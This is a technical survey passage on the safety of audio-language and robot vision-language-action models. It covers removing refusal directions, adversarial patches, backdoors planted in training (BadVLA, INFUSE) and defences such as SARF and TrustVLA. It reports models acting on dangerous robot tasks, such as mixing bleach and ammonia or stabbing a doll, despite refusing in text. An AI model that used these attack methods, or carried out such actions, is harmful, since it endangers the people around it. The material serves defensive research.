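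### Do speech and text share a refusal direction?

The cosine similarity of 0.97 between the speech and text vectors seems to conflict with *SARSteer*, where Lin and colleagues found that two vectors computed from speech raised attack success. A difference between models cannot explain the conflict, because both vectors also failed in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model in which the 0.97 was measured.

Both groups used synthetic speech, but Lin and colleagues also typed an instruction to answer the spoken question. Their inputs therefore resemble the text-and-speech form in AdvBench-Omni, where the refusal signal is weaker, rather than the speech-only form behind the 0.97 figure. This difference does not explain the failure either, because Wang and colleagues raised safe answers on the text-and-speech form from 83.7% to 99.6% by steering along the text vector with α = 0.05. The share of harmless requests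 answered fell from 98.3% to 85.6%.

A better explanation is that Lin and colleagues computed their first vector as safe minus harmful instead of harmful minus safe. Wang and colleagues' result cannot confirm this, because they steered with a vector derived from text, not speech.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested a speech vector with the usual sign. They computed it from pairs of harmful and harmless recordings in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusal at the first token of its answer:

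G = log Σ e^z (refusal openings) − log Σ e^z (compliant openings)

Here z is the model's raw score for a token. Refusal openings include "Sorry" and "Cannot", and compliant ones include "Sure" and "Here". A higher G means a stronger tendency to refuse.

Adding the speech vector at layer 16 raised G by 7.24 on harmless recordings, while adding random vectors lowered it by 0.24. Removing the component along the speech vector lowered G on harmful recordings from 6.85 to −0.25. So a direction taken from speech can move the model towards refusal. Subtracting it, as Lin and colleagues' first method in effect did, should move the model away from refusal.

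Foo and Lee also removed the text direction while the model processed speech. This had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction, even though the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.76. The effect is better evidence of transfer than the similarity. The similarity was 0.97 in AdvBench-Omni, so it depends on the prompts, the layer or both. Even 0.76 is higher than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues typically found between different kinds of refusal within text.

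These results may not generalise far. Foo and Lee's harmless requests followed templates, while the harmful ones had natural wording. With natural harmless questions, the effect of removing the direction at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. A change in G doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 49% of Voxtral-Mini's, 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's. How much speech and text share may also vary by model. In Roh and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless transcripts weakened refusal of speech in Qwen2.5-Omni but not in Audio Flamingo 3.

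The first method probably failed because of the sign rather than speech itself. The sign cannot explain the second method's failure, which may come from differences in topic or badly sorted examples.

One experiment could decide between the explanations for the first method. A researcher would compute the harmful-minus-safe vector twice in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, once from the recordings of Lin and colleagues' paired questions and once from typed versions. The researcher would then add each vector, its reverse and a random vector of the same length to harmful and harmless test questions, spoken and typed, at the same layers and strengths, and score the complete answers. If the sign is the cause, both vectors will lower attack success for spoken and typed questions, and their reverses will raise it. If speech is the cause, the vector from the recordings will fail with either sign, while the typed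 one will still work on typed questions.

Foo and Lee's results also suggest that a layer that works well for detection may be a poor place to steer. At layer 8, a score along the speech direction separated harmful from harmless recordings almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.997), but removing the direction there changed G by only 0.10. The largest effects were at layers 15 to 18, which are nearly the same layers that OmniSteer uses.

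### Harm that exists only in the combination

In AdvBench-Omni, the harmful words usually stay together in one channel, so a filter that reads the picture could find them. Omni-SafetyBench repeats the harmful phrase in the picture and the sound. Neither dataset is designed to test footage and sound that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

A cleaning video might show someone pouring either ammonia or bleach into a bucket while a voice tells the viewer to add one of the two. Mixing the two chemicals releases toxic gas.

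| Footage | Voice says to add ammonia | Voice says to add bleach |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | Harmless | Dangerous |
| Bleach | Dangerous | Harmless |

Suppose a detector gives the footage a score f and the soundtrack a score s, then adds them. Write A for ammonia and B for bleach. The two dangerous videos have the same total as the two harmless ones:

[f(A) + s(B)] + [f(B) + s(A)] = [f(A) + s(A)] + [f(B) + s(B)]

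No threshold can therefore put both dangerous videos above it and both harmless ones below it. Taking the higher of the two scores also fails, because if both harmless videos are below the threshold, all four separate scores are too, and so are both dangerous videos. Training either detector better would not help.

Encoder hardening cannot solve this problem either, because the embedding of each channel may already be correct. The architectures described here combine the channels inside the language model, so a defence has to act there. Even then, a detector can find the danger only if the model represents how the footage and the voice relate. Steering every such video towards refusal would also block the harmless ones.

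The OmniSteer test closest to a split request used HoliSafeBench, which covers all combinations of safe and unsafe pictures with safe and unsafe text. With OmniSteer, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 85.3% of the benchmark's harmful requests safely, up from 48.2%, and the share of harmless requests it answered stayed at 98.5%. This is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues report only one average for all the harmful combinations, and the benchmark has no sound or video.

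Some newer work addresses combined inputs, mostly with separate guard models. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark of about 11,000 attacks on systems that generate video with sound. It distinguishes "composed harm", where harmless inputs become harmful together, from "diluted harm", where harmless context hides the harmful part. It also proposes PerceptGuard, a guard that takes all the channels as input. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents a guard that reasons about text, images, video and audio before giving a verdict. *MCBench* (2026) instead tests the omni-modal models themselves on combinations of visuals, audio and speech.

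A developer could use sets of four videos like the one above to test a hidden-state detector. With D for the detector's score, the quantity to measure is

I = [D(A, B) + D(B, A)] − [D(A, A) + D(B, B)]

where the first letter is the footage and the second is the voice. I is zero for any detector that adds separate scores. If I is clearly positive across many such sets, the hidden states contain information about the combination, and a defence could try to use it. If I is zero or negative for a set, no threshold on that score can separate its two dangerous videos from its two harmless ones.

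## Does a hardened vision encoder protect a robot from manipulated images?

A hardened encoder protects a robot only partly, and the degree of protection depends on the type of manipulation. In simulation, an early defence of this kind raised a robot model's task success from 0% to 34% on scenes with a manipulated patch, and lowered it only slightly on clean scenes. Patches that capture the model's attention still defeated the defence almost every time. Later defences also stabilise the attention, or repair the image while the robot moves. Backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, need a different approach.

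### Why this defence transfers so directly

Most vision-language-action models use an image encoder that others trained on images and text. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that developers usually freeze this encoder or tune it only lightly during robot training. A developer can therefore swap in a hardened encoder, as with FARE in LLaVA, without retraining the language model or the part that outputs movements.

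FARE and LORE still don't fully match the attacks a robot faces, because they harden an encoder against tiny changes to every pixel, and making those changes requires control of the digital image. An attacker who can only alter the robot's surroundings would more likely use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the camera's view. The patch is plainly visible, and the attacker optimises it to disturb the model wherever it appears in the image.

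### Training the encoder to ignore a patch

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, present both a patch attack, called EDPA, and a defence against it. The attack pushes the embeddings of a patched image away from those of the clean image and disturbs their match with the instruction. The defence fine-tunes the encoder to undo this. Write E₀ for the original encoder, E for the new one, v for a clean camera image and v′ for the same image with a patch. The loss is

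L = ½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps clean images at their original embeddings, and the second pulls patched images towards the embeddings of their clean versions. FARE uses only a worst-case version of the second term.

The training images come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The patch covers about 5% of each image. Xu and colleagues train the encoder on every intermediate version of the patch as well as the finished one. They restart the patch from random noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder learns to ignore more than one pattern.

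They tested the defence on OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that takes images from a single camera. The LIBERO benchmark has four suites of ten tasks each, and the model attempted each task 50 times with each of three random seeds. The table shows success rates calculated from their failure rates.

| Suite | Clean, original encoder | Clean, hardened | EDPA patch, original encoder | EDPA patch, hardened |
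|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 60.6% |
| Object | 88.0% | 82.7% | 0.0% | 41.4% |
| Goal | 73.1% | 77.2% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| Long | 51.9% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Average | 74.7% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 34.2% |

Hardening reduced the robot's score on clean scenes by only about 1.5 points, a much smaller drop than FARE caused in LLaVA. This may be partly because the robot's encoder only has to handle a limited range of simulated scenes.

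The defence also helped against patches the encoder had not seen in training. With a patch of random noise, the robot's average success rate rose from about 53% to 73%. Against two older attacks, which optimise a patch to distort the robot's movements directly, it rose from about 3% to 22% and 39%. The encoder therefore learned more than how to ignore EDPA's own patterns, but the robot is still not well protected, since it failed more than 60% of the time against both older attacks.

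### From similar embeddings to safe movement

If a patched image and the clean one had identical embeddings, the model would compute the same movement for both. Hardening only makes the embeddings similar, and a small difference may matter more for a robot than for a chatbot. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small error at one step can alter the next observation and grow over a long task.

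A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a patch adds an error of 0.5 mm to the gripper's position at every step, always in the same direction. Let e(t) be the total error after t steps, and let the factor a describe what happens to earlier error:

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + 0.5 mm

With a = 1, errors add up. With a = 1.02, each step also increases the earlier error by 2%, perhaps because the robot now sees the object from a less familiar angle. With a = 0.9, the robot detects part of its mistake and removes 10% of the earlier error at each step. All figures in the table are illustrative and do not come from a robot.

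| Earlier error | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays (a = 1) | 5.0 mm | 25.0 mm | 50.0 mm |
| Grows by 2% (a = 1.02) | 5.5 mm | 42.3 mm | 156.1 mm |
| Shrinks by 10% (a = 0.9) | 3.3 mm | 4.97 mm | just under 5 mm |

After ten steps, the errors in the three cases are similar. After 100, the largest is more than 30 times the smallest, although the encoder is equally good in all three.

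Suppose the gripper misses its object if it is more than 10 mm off after 100 steps. The gripper can then tolerate at most 1 mm of added error per step from the patch if feedback shrinks earlier errors, 0.1 mm if errors add up, and 0.03 mm if they grow. No single threshold for embedding similarity can guarantee safe movement in all three cases. Hardening that cut the error per step by 80%, from 0.5 to 0.1 mm, would still leave the gripper 31 mm off after 100 steps if errors grow.

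The direction of the errors matters too. Independent random errors of 0.5 mm per step partly cancel, typically adding up to about 0.5 × √100 = 5 mm after 100 steps. A patch that stays in view can push the arm the same way at every step, so its errors need not cancel. The patch can also weaken the robot's corrections, because the robot detects its errors through the camera that the patch is disturbing.

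Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with small errors accumulating over a task. With the hardened encoder, the success rate on patched scenes was 74% of the rate on clean scenes for the Spatial tasks, but only 17% for the Long tasks. However, a longer task also offers more chances for a single serious mistake, so these figures alone don't establish that small errors accumulated. To find out, researchers would have to record the embedding difference and the position error at every step, and check whether small early differences predict large late errors.

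Success rates are also only a rough measure of safety. A robot that stops short of a cup and one that knocks it off the table both fail the task, and a robot that hits something on the way may still count as successful.

### Patches that capture attention

Hardening against EDPA patches gives every part of the image the same weight, but the model relies on some parts more than others. When it chooses a movement, it gives each image token an attention weight that determines how much the token influences the result. Suppose an image has 256 tokens and a patch covers 13 of them. With equal attention, those 13 would have about 5% of the influence. If the patch attracts 60% of the attention, the gripper, the object and everything else share the remaining 40%. An encoder can therefore restore nearly all the tokens and reach a low average error while the robot still attends mostly to the patch.

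Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, built a patch attack called AGSD to exploit this weakness, and a defence called SARF. Like the EDPA defence, SARF changes only the vision encoder. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, processes the clean image while the model with the new encoder, the student, processes the disturbed one. Training minimises

L = 0.5 L(features) + 1.0 L(attention) + 0.3 L(geometry)

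- The feature term keeps the direction of each image token's embedding close to the teacher's.
- The attention term compares how teacher and student distribute attention over the image when they produce a movement. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.
- The geometry term preserves the similarities between pairs of image tokens, giving most weight to the regions that the instruction refers to.

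Only the encoder's weights change, but the attention term still affects which parts of the image the policy attends to, because the language model computes attention from the embeddings it receives.

The table shows OpenVLA's average success across the four LIBERO suites. For SARF, Zhang and colleagues re-optimised the attention-capturing patches after hardening, so the attack could adapt.

| Scene | No defence | EDPA defence | SARF |
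|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.8% | 73.3% | 76.6% |
| EDPA patch | 0.0% | 34.2% | 72.6% |
| Attention-capturing patch | 0.0% | 3.5% | 71.4% |

The direct comparison may not have put the two defences through the same test. All 20 failure rates that Zhang and colleagues give for the EDPA defence on clean scenes and against older patches match Xu and colleagues' published values to the decimal place. Zhang and colleagues may have copied these rates, although most of the error margins differ. Their figures for the attention-capturing patch are new.

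An experiment that removed one term at a time gives better evidence that attention matters. On the Spatial tasks, full SARF failed 17.0% of the time under the attention-capturing patch, compared with 87.5% without the attention term and 54.4% with the attention term alone. Removing the feature term raised failures on clean scenes from 14.4% to 31.6%. Stable attention is therefore necessary against this attack, but the robot also needs reliable embeddings of what it attends to.

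SARF adds no delay, because the deployed model has the same size and structure as before. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on a real PiPER arm with a printed patch. They ran 100 trials of each of three tasks: moving an object, opening a drawer and stacking. The undefended model succeeded 72.0% of the time without the patch and 23.0% with it. With the patch, the EDPA defence raised success to 40.7% and SARF to 65.0%. They did not report either defence's success rate on the real arm without the patch, so how much the defences lower success in ordinary use is known only from simulation.

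### Stronger attacks and reused hardening

Attackers can also optimise a new patch against the hardened encoder. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA with a second camera on the wrist. They also asked whether hardening from one set of tasks can protect a model for another. To reuse it, they subtract the original encoder's weights from the hardened ones and add the difference to the other model's encoder:

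Δ = θ(hardened) − θ(original)

θ(protected) = θ(target) + Δ

This works only if both encoders share the same architecture and starting weights. It requires no adversarial training on the new tasks.

The researchers combine the updates from the Spatial and Object tasks by averaging them, then scaling the mean from a length of 7.8 back to 10.6, the average length of the two updates. The mean is shorter because the updates point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.09. The table gives success with patches in both camera views. A "fixed" patch targets the original model, and a "new" one targets the defended model.

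| Defence | Goal, fixed patch | Goal, new patch | Long, fixed patch | Long, new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| EDPA defence on the target tasks | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| One reused update (Spatial) | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Two reused updates, mean stretched | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

Tests with fixed patches can overstate protection. With the new patches, the EDPA-defended model's success on the Long tasks fell by almost half, though it was still more than four times the undefended model's. The reused updates protected the model nearly as well as hardening it directly. This is a stronger form of transfer than Xu and colleagues showed, because both the weight changes and the training procedure carry over.

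Results also depend heavily on the model and set-up. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* reports a 60.4% success rate for the EDPA defence on patched Goal tasks with the original OpenVLA, compared with 26.1% in Xu and colleagues' test. Neither figure reliably predicts performance on a different robot.

Reusing the weights does not extend the defence to new kinds of attack. Against attention-capturing patches on OpenVLA, updates from the EDPA defence gave 2.0% success on Goal and 0.8% on Long, while updates from SARF gave 71.8% and 43.2%. The reused weights therefore appear to keep both the protection and the gaps of the original training.

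On a real PiPER arm with π₀, another robot model, printed EDPA patches cut average success from 68.0% to 20.3% over four tasks. The EDPA defence raised it to 48.5%, and two reused updates raised it to 45.8%. Each task had 100 trials per condition. This supports the simulation results, but the robot still failed about half the time with these defences. The researchers also do not report re-optimising patches against the defended models for the real-robot test.

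### Repairing the image while the robot moves

A developer who cannot retrain the encoder can look for the patch at run time. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the encoder's attention to decide which part of the image to edit. It is a hybrid because it reads the model's internals but changes the pixels.

The method first looks for regions that attract attention persistently. The arm and gripper do so too, for good reason, so it uses the robot's joint positions to calculate where they appear in the image and gives those areas less weight. It then tries several edits on each suspicious region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. An edit qualifies only if a different kind of edit to the same region leaves the model attending to the rest of the scene in a similar way. The method ranks the qualifying edits by

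J = (m₀ − m)/m₀ + 0.3 · ΔH/(s + |ΔH|)

where m₀ and m are the attention on the region before and after the edit, ΔH is the drop in the model's uncertainty about its next movement, and s is a constant set on normal images. If an edit cuts the region's attention from 0.40 to 0.10, the first term is 0.75. The second term can never add more than 0.3, so attention usually decides the ranking.

RECLAIM keeps the chosen edit for up to 20 steps before searching again, and it remembers earlier choices. When Zhu and colleagues made it search afresh at every step with no memory, the success rate under one attack fell from 52.9% to 4.2%.

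RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate under four patch attacks from between 0% and 9% to between 38% and 55%. Under one of them, EDPA, the rate rose from 3.3% to 53.8%. RECLAIM helped a second robot model, NORA, much less, raising its success rate only from 37.1% to 40.1%, compared with 61.3% on clean scenes. Zhu and colleagues made the patches in advance and did not compare RECLAIM with a hardened encoder. It is therefore unknown how RECLAIM compares with SARF, or how well it works against an attacker who knows how it works.

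The edits can also hurt performance. On clean scenes, average success hardly changed, at 68.8% without RECLAIM and 67.5% with it, but success on the Long tasks fell from 50% to 30% (from 10 to 6 of 20 runs). That sample is small, but in a larger test with a harmless grey square in view, success on the Long tasks fell similarly, from 53% to 28% over 60 runs.

Delay is a more serious obstacle. RECLAIM takes 549 milliseconds per step on average, about twice the undefended model's 265 milliseconds. Most steps take about as long as without the defence, but each full search takes 5.9 seconds. All the tests ran in simulation. A real robot would have to hold still during the search or continue with an outdated view while people and objects around it could move.

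Unlike a chatbot, a robot also has joint readings that show where its arm is. Xu and colleagues found that their optimised patches often look like parts of a robot arm, and suggested that the encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes checking the robot's visual features against its joint readings. Attacks adapted to preserve those features or evade detection became about as weak as random noise. This defence is promising against attacks that make the robot misjudge its own position, but a patch that hides only the target object might not create a mismatch for it to detect.

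### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger. The trigger may be a small visual pattern or an ordinary object. The robot works normally when the trigger is absent, so tests on clean scenes don't reveal the backdoor. Liu and colleagues classify backdoors as supply-chain attacks even when the trigger is visual, because the attacker first gains control during development.

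Hardening an encoder against patches does not address backdoors. An EDPA patch works by distorting the encoder's representation of the scene, and hardening trains the encoder to resist that distortion. A backdoor can work even when the representation is accurate. If the trigger is a purple block and the planted behaviour sits in the language model, hardening trains the encoder to keep representing the block correctly, so the language model should still receive the trigger. Hardening might weaken a trigger that resembles the patches used in training, but the hardening experiments above did not include backdoored models.

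In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied BadVLA and INFUSE, two backdoors in OpenVLA. With either backdoor, the model's success rate on LIBERO tasks stayed above 92% in ordinary use and fell to zero when the trigger appeared. INFUSE worked even after a user had fine-tuned the model on clean data, so further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Compressing the image or adding noise to it did not help against BadVLA either.

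TrustVLA looks for the effect of a trigger in the hidden states. At every layer, it uses the language model's output weights to compute raw scores for the V words in the vocabulary. It adds up the exponentials of these scores to get the total evidence E, then computes an uncertainty for each token:

u = V/(E + 2V)

In a normal scene, the uncertainty u varies across the image, but a trigger made it nearly uniform in the two backdoored models. A toy example with V = 100 shows how this can happen. Three image tokens with evidence of 50, 100 and 400 have uncertainties of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.17. If a trigger adds 10,000 to the evidence of each token, all three uncertainties fall to about 0.01.

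TrustVLA combines this sign with two others: how evidence builds up across layers and how much uncertainty varies at the first layer. It raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds a threshold set on clean runs, so it needs no examples of the trigger. It then searches for small regions that gain attention in the later layers and covers each one in turn. If covering a region brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA fills that region in from its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the model. If covering any one region of up to about 6% of the image doesn't bring the score back to normal, it switches to a fail-safe state.

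With the trigger present, the defence restored success rates on the four LIBERO suites to 84.0–97.6% against BadVLA and 86.6–97.4% against INFUSE. The detector flagged 3,989 of 4,000 runs with a trigger and none of 4,000 clean runs. Fu and colleagues set the detection threshold in the same simulator that produced the clean runs, so a different kitchen or different lighting could produce more false alarms.

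They also tested TrustVLA on a real arm controlled by a backdoored version of π₀.₅, with 30 runs of each task per condition. In a task with strawberries, the model succeeded 17 times without the trigger, once with it, and 15 times with the trigger when TrustVLA was in use. In a task with blocks, the corresponding numbers were 28, 1 and 24.

TrustVLA works only if it can find the trigger and remove it. If the trigger is the cup the robot is supposed to pick up, painting over it also removes the target. A colour filter used as a trigger covers the whole image, so there is no small region to repair. Fu and colleagues don't claim robustness to such triggers, or to attackers who imitate normal uncertainty to avoid detection.

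## What can be steered in a model that outputs movements instead of words?

Steering can change how fast or how high a robot arm moves, and one method made simulated robots much less likely to carry out instructions that mention a hazard. But most vision-language-action models, also called robot policies, learn by copying successful demonstrations and have never refused anything, so there are no refusals from which to compute a refusal direction. A fixed direction also probably can't capture danger that depends on the scene rather than the instruction.

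### Refusal survives in a written plan but not in control

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of robot. In the first, a language model, usually a chat model that has learned to refuse, makes a plan that separate skills carry out. In the second, one model outputs the movements. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the chat model's refusal remains when it controls the robot directly.

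One study tested seven leading closed models on five dangerous tasks for a two-armed robot. Only one instruction sounds violent ("stab the thing that's not the bread please", with a baby doll present). The other four sound ordinary but are dangerous because of the objects involved, such as a can of compressed air that the robot is asked to put on the burner. The table shows how often the models refused in simulation.

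| What the model had to produce | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Instructions for a user, in text | 73% |
| Its own plan as a robot, in text | 84% |
| Code that moves the robot | 25% |
| Gripper positions, from camera images | 19% |
| Gripper positions, with a list of the objects | 18% |

The list of objects hardly changed the result, so failure to recognise the objects cannot explain the whole drop. With the list, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 written plans but in none of the gripper-control trials. On the real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 gripper-control trials.

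The transcripts show several causes, the most common being that the model misidentified the object. In other trials it named the object but did not work out the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to mix the contents in 18 of those 21. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the doll in three trials and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused this task every time in text.

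These causes need different defences. Steering towards refusal might help a model that recognises the danger and acts anyway, but a detector will find little sign of danger if the model misidentifies the doll as a bag. Sun and colleagues did not examine hidden states. With an open-weight model, one could compute the refusal direction from text, then compare how strongly the same request projects onto it when the model writes a plan and when it moves the gripper.

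A developer could also make the model write a plan before it acts, and check for refusal in the plan. The 84% is encouraging, but those prompts named the objects correctly, and a planner that relies on cameras may misname them. Each task was also worded only one way.

Even a model that doesn't output movements can refuse far fewer harmful requests when its task changes. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model refused 78.0% of harmful requests about pictures when it had to answer a question, but only 9.7% when it had to locate an object. Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for locating objects to 96.5%. This suggests that refusal training has to cover the kind of output a model will produce.

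### Policies that have never refused

Most vision-language-action models learn through behaviour cloning, which Li and colleagues write as a loss over expert demonstrations:

L = −average of Σ log π(action | observations so far, instruction)

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action at each step. The loss falls as the policy copies the expert more closely. If every demonstration shows a completed task, nothing in training teaches the policy to leave a task undone.

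One could still subtract the model's mean hidden state for harmless instructions from its mean for harmful ones. A detector might use the difference, but adding it to the hidden states would not trigger a refusal, because the model has not learned to refuse.

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe and unsafe tasks that need nearly the same movement, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The tasks in each pair differ in both instruction and target. The researchers trained four such policies on the safe tasks only, and as the policies got better at these, they also completed more of the unsafe ones.

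The benchmark distinguishes refusing a task from failing at it through clumsiness by recording three stages: the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, the robot reaches a point where harm is imminent ("commit"), and it completes the task. In the socket task, the policy NORA looks slightly safer than another policy, VLA-Adapter, if only completed unsafe runs are counted (34% against 36%), but it reached the commit stage more often (62% against 46%).

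Chen and colleagues then added an equal number of refusal demonstrations, in which the arm approaches the work area and returns to its home position before the commit stage. The table gives simulation averages.

| Policy and training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks reaching commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
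| π₀, safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π₀, with refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

On a real robot arm, the same training cut π₀'s completion of unsafe tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe completion stayed about the same (46.0% and 47.4%). In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs that look alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policies partly learned surface patterns.

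This training also produces runs in which the policy holds back, which were missing before. A developer could compare the hidden states from these runs with those from completed runs to look for a refusal direction for movements. Chen and colleagues studied only the robots' behaviour, so it is still unknown whether such a direction exists or would work on hazards outside the training data.

### A dictionary of dangerous concepts

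A defence can work without refusals by looking for dangerous things. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a dictionary of directions for concepts such as "knife", "gasoline" and "bowl".

1. An image-text model lists the important objects and substances in the robot's training images and instructions. The standard dictionary has 128 concepts.
2. A language model writes sentences about each concept in the style of robot instructions, and rates how dangerous the concept is from 0 to 1. The prompt gives it reference values, such as 0.02 for a paper towel and 0.85 for a bleach bottle.
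3. The robot policy processes each sentence with an image. The researchers record the hidden state at the last layer and use principal component analysis to find the main direction of variation for each concept.

At run time, the method approximates the current hidden state h as a mixture of a few concepts. With the concept directions as the columns of a matrix D, it looks for the coefficients z that minimise

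‖h − Dz‖² + λ₁‖z‖₁ + λ₂‖z‖²

The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, and the third keeps the result stable when directions overlap. The danger score adds up the harmful concepts, each weighted by its danger rating w:

s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|

If s is above 0.85, the method shrinks the coefficients of the eight riskiest concepts by 60% and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. With uᵢ as the direction of concept i, this amounts to

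h′ = h − 0.6 Σ zᵢuᵢ, summed over those eight concepts

Unlike a fixed push towards refusal, the change therefore depends on how strongly each concept is present.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on OpenVLA and π₀.₅ in the LIBERO simulator. They reworded ordinary tasks to make them hazardous, for example by calling a mug "poisoned". The only other defence in this test was a prompt to avoid unsafe actions.

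| Model and defence | Harmful tasks carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, none | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA, safety prompt | 41.2% | 67.4% |
| OpenVLA, concept dictionary | 7.8% | 75.8% |
| π₀.₅, none | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| π₀.₅, safety prompt | 44.5% | 69.2% |
| π₀.₅, concept dictionary | 9.1% | 76.9% |

The loss on ordinary tasks is small, and the method needs no retraining. But the prompt is a weak comparison because it asks for "a safe refusal", which these policies cannot state because they output only movements. The danger also exists only in the instruction, since the simulated mug is the same whether or not the instruction calls it poisoned. A text classifier that reads the instruction before the robot starts might do equally well, and would be a more informative baseline.

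It is also unclear what the robots did instead of the harmful tasks. Removing the signal of danger can make a language model comply, as Arditi and colleagues found when they removed the refusal direction. If the method only erased "gasoline" from an instruction to put a gasoline can on the stove, the robot might still put the can there. The low rate of harmful tasks suggests that this rarely happened, but the arm may have stalled, dropped the object or moved somewhere unexpected.

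As a control, Wen and colleagues rated all 128 concepts as equally dangerous. OpenVLA still carried out only 8.4% of the harmful tasks, but task completion on another benchmark was 52.1%, compared with 59.2% with the normal ratings. The ratings therefore seem to matter more for preserving performance on ordinary tasks than for stopping harmful ones.

The method also worked on image-text models that act as planners. On BadRobot, a set of jailbreaks for robots, it cut attack success in Llama-3.2-Vision from 73.8% to 6.3%, while an earlier defence called CCE cut it only to 63.6%. On Qwen2-VL, attack success was 5.4% with the method and 7.7% with CCE.

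The results on IS-Bench, which tests household tasks where risks arise partway through, are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL completed 66.5% of tasks without the method and 59.2% with it. The paper reports that the share completed safely rose from 27.3% to 72.5%, but it counts a task as a safe success only if the model completes it, so the share of all tasks completed safely with the method cannot exceed 59.2%. If the reported shares are of completed tasks only, the share of all tasks completed safely rose from about 18% to 43%.

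### The same movement, with and without a hand

The instruction "put the knife on the table" is safe for a robot to follow if the table is clear, but dangerous if someone's hand is where the knife will land. The instruction, the object and the planned movement are the same in both cases.

A concept dictionary here could, for example, give "knife" a danger rating of 0.7 and "hand" a rating of 0.4, and each concept could have a coefficient of 0.9 when the object is in view. These ratings and coefficients are invented, but the threshold of 0.85 is the one Wen and colleagues use.

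| Scene | Knife | Hand | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table clear | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 | No change |
| Hand on the target spot | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.99 | Weakens both concepts |
| Hand at the far end of the table | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.99 | Weakens both concepts |

The score separates the first scene from the second, but it is the same for the second and third, even though the third is safe. Changing the ratings cannot fix this, because the score depends on whether a hand is present, not on where it is. The example also works only if a visible hand activates the "hand" direction when the instruction doesn't mention a hand. The LIBERO hazards don't test this, because they were added to the instructions.

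The response may be worse than the false alarm, because shrinking both coefficients by 60% weakens the policy's representation of the hand just when the policy most needs to avoid it. The problem extends beyond this example, since Wen and colleagues list "child" among their harmful concepts.

A direction for the relation between knife and hand would need different data. One could record many scenes with the same instruction, the same knife and a hand always in view, and compute

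v = μ(hand on target spot) − μ(hand elsewhere)

The presence of a hand then cancels out. If v also works on new tables, camera angles and target spots, the policy represents the relation in a form that a fixed direction can use. A v that works only in the original scene may just reflect one region of the image. Even a good v would react to a sponge placed on a hand, so the defence would have to combine it with a signal for sharp objects. The hand can also move after the robot has started, so the check has to be repeated.

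### Steering how a robot moves

Speed and height are easier targets, because they describe the movement itself. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the fact that part of each layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

The weights f depend on the input x, but the vectors w do not. Multiplying a vector w by the model's output weights shows which words that vector promotes. Häon and colleagues picked groups of vectors that promote words such as "fast" or "slow" and set their weights f to a constant.

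In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's gripper move an average of 28% further than the "slow" groups. Steering towards "low" also reduced how high a real arm lifted a toy, while "high" made little difference. The speed test on the real arm was less direct because the robot carried out only the unsteered movements, which the researchers compared with what the steered model would have done. "Slow" gave the smallest steps, while "fast" gave steps about the same size as those without steering. Random vectors had little effect, so the meaning of the chosen vectors seems to matter.

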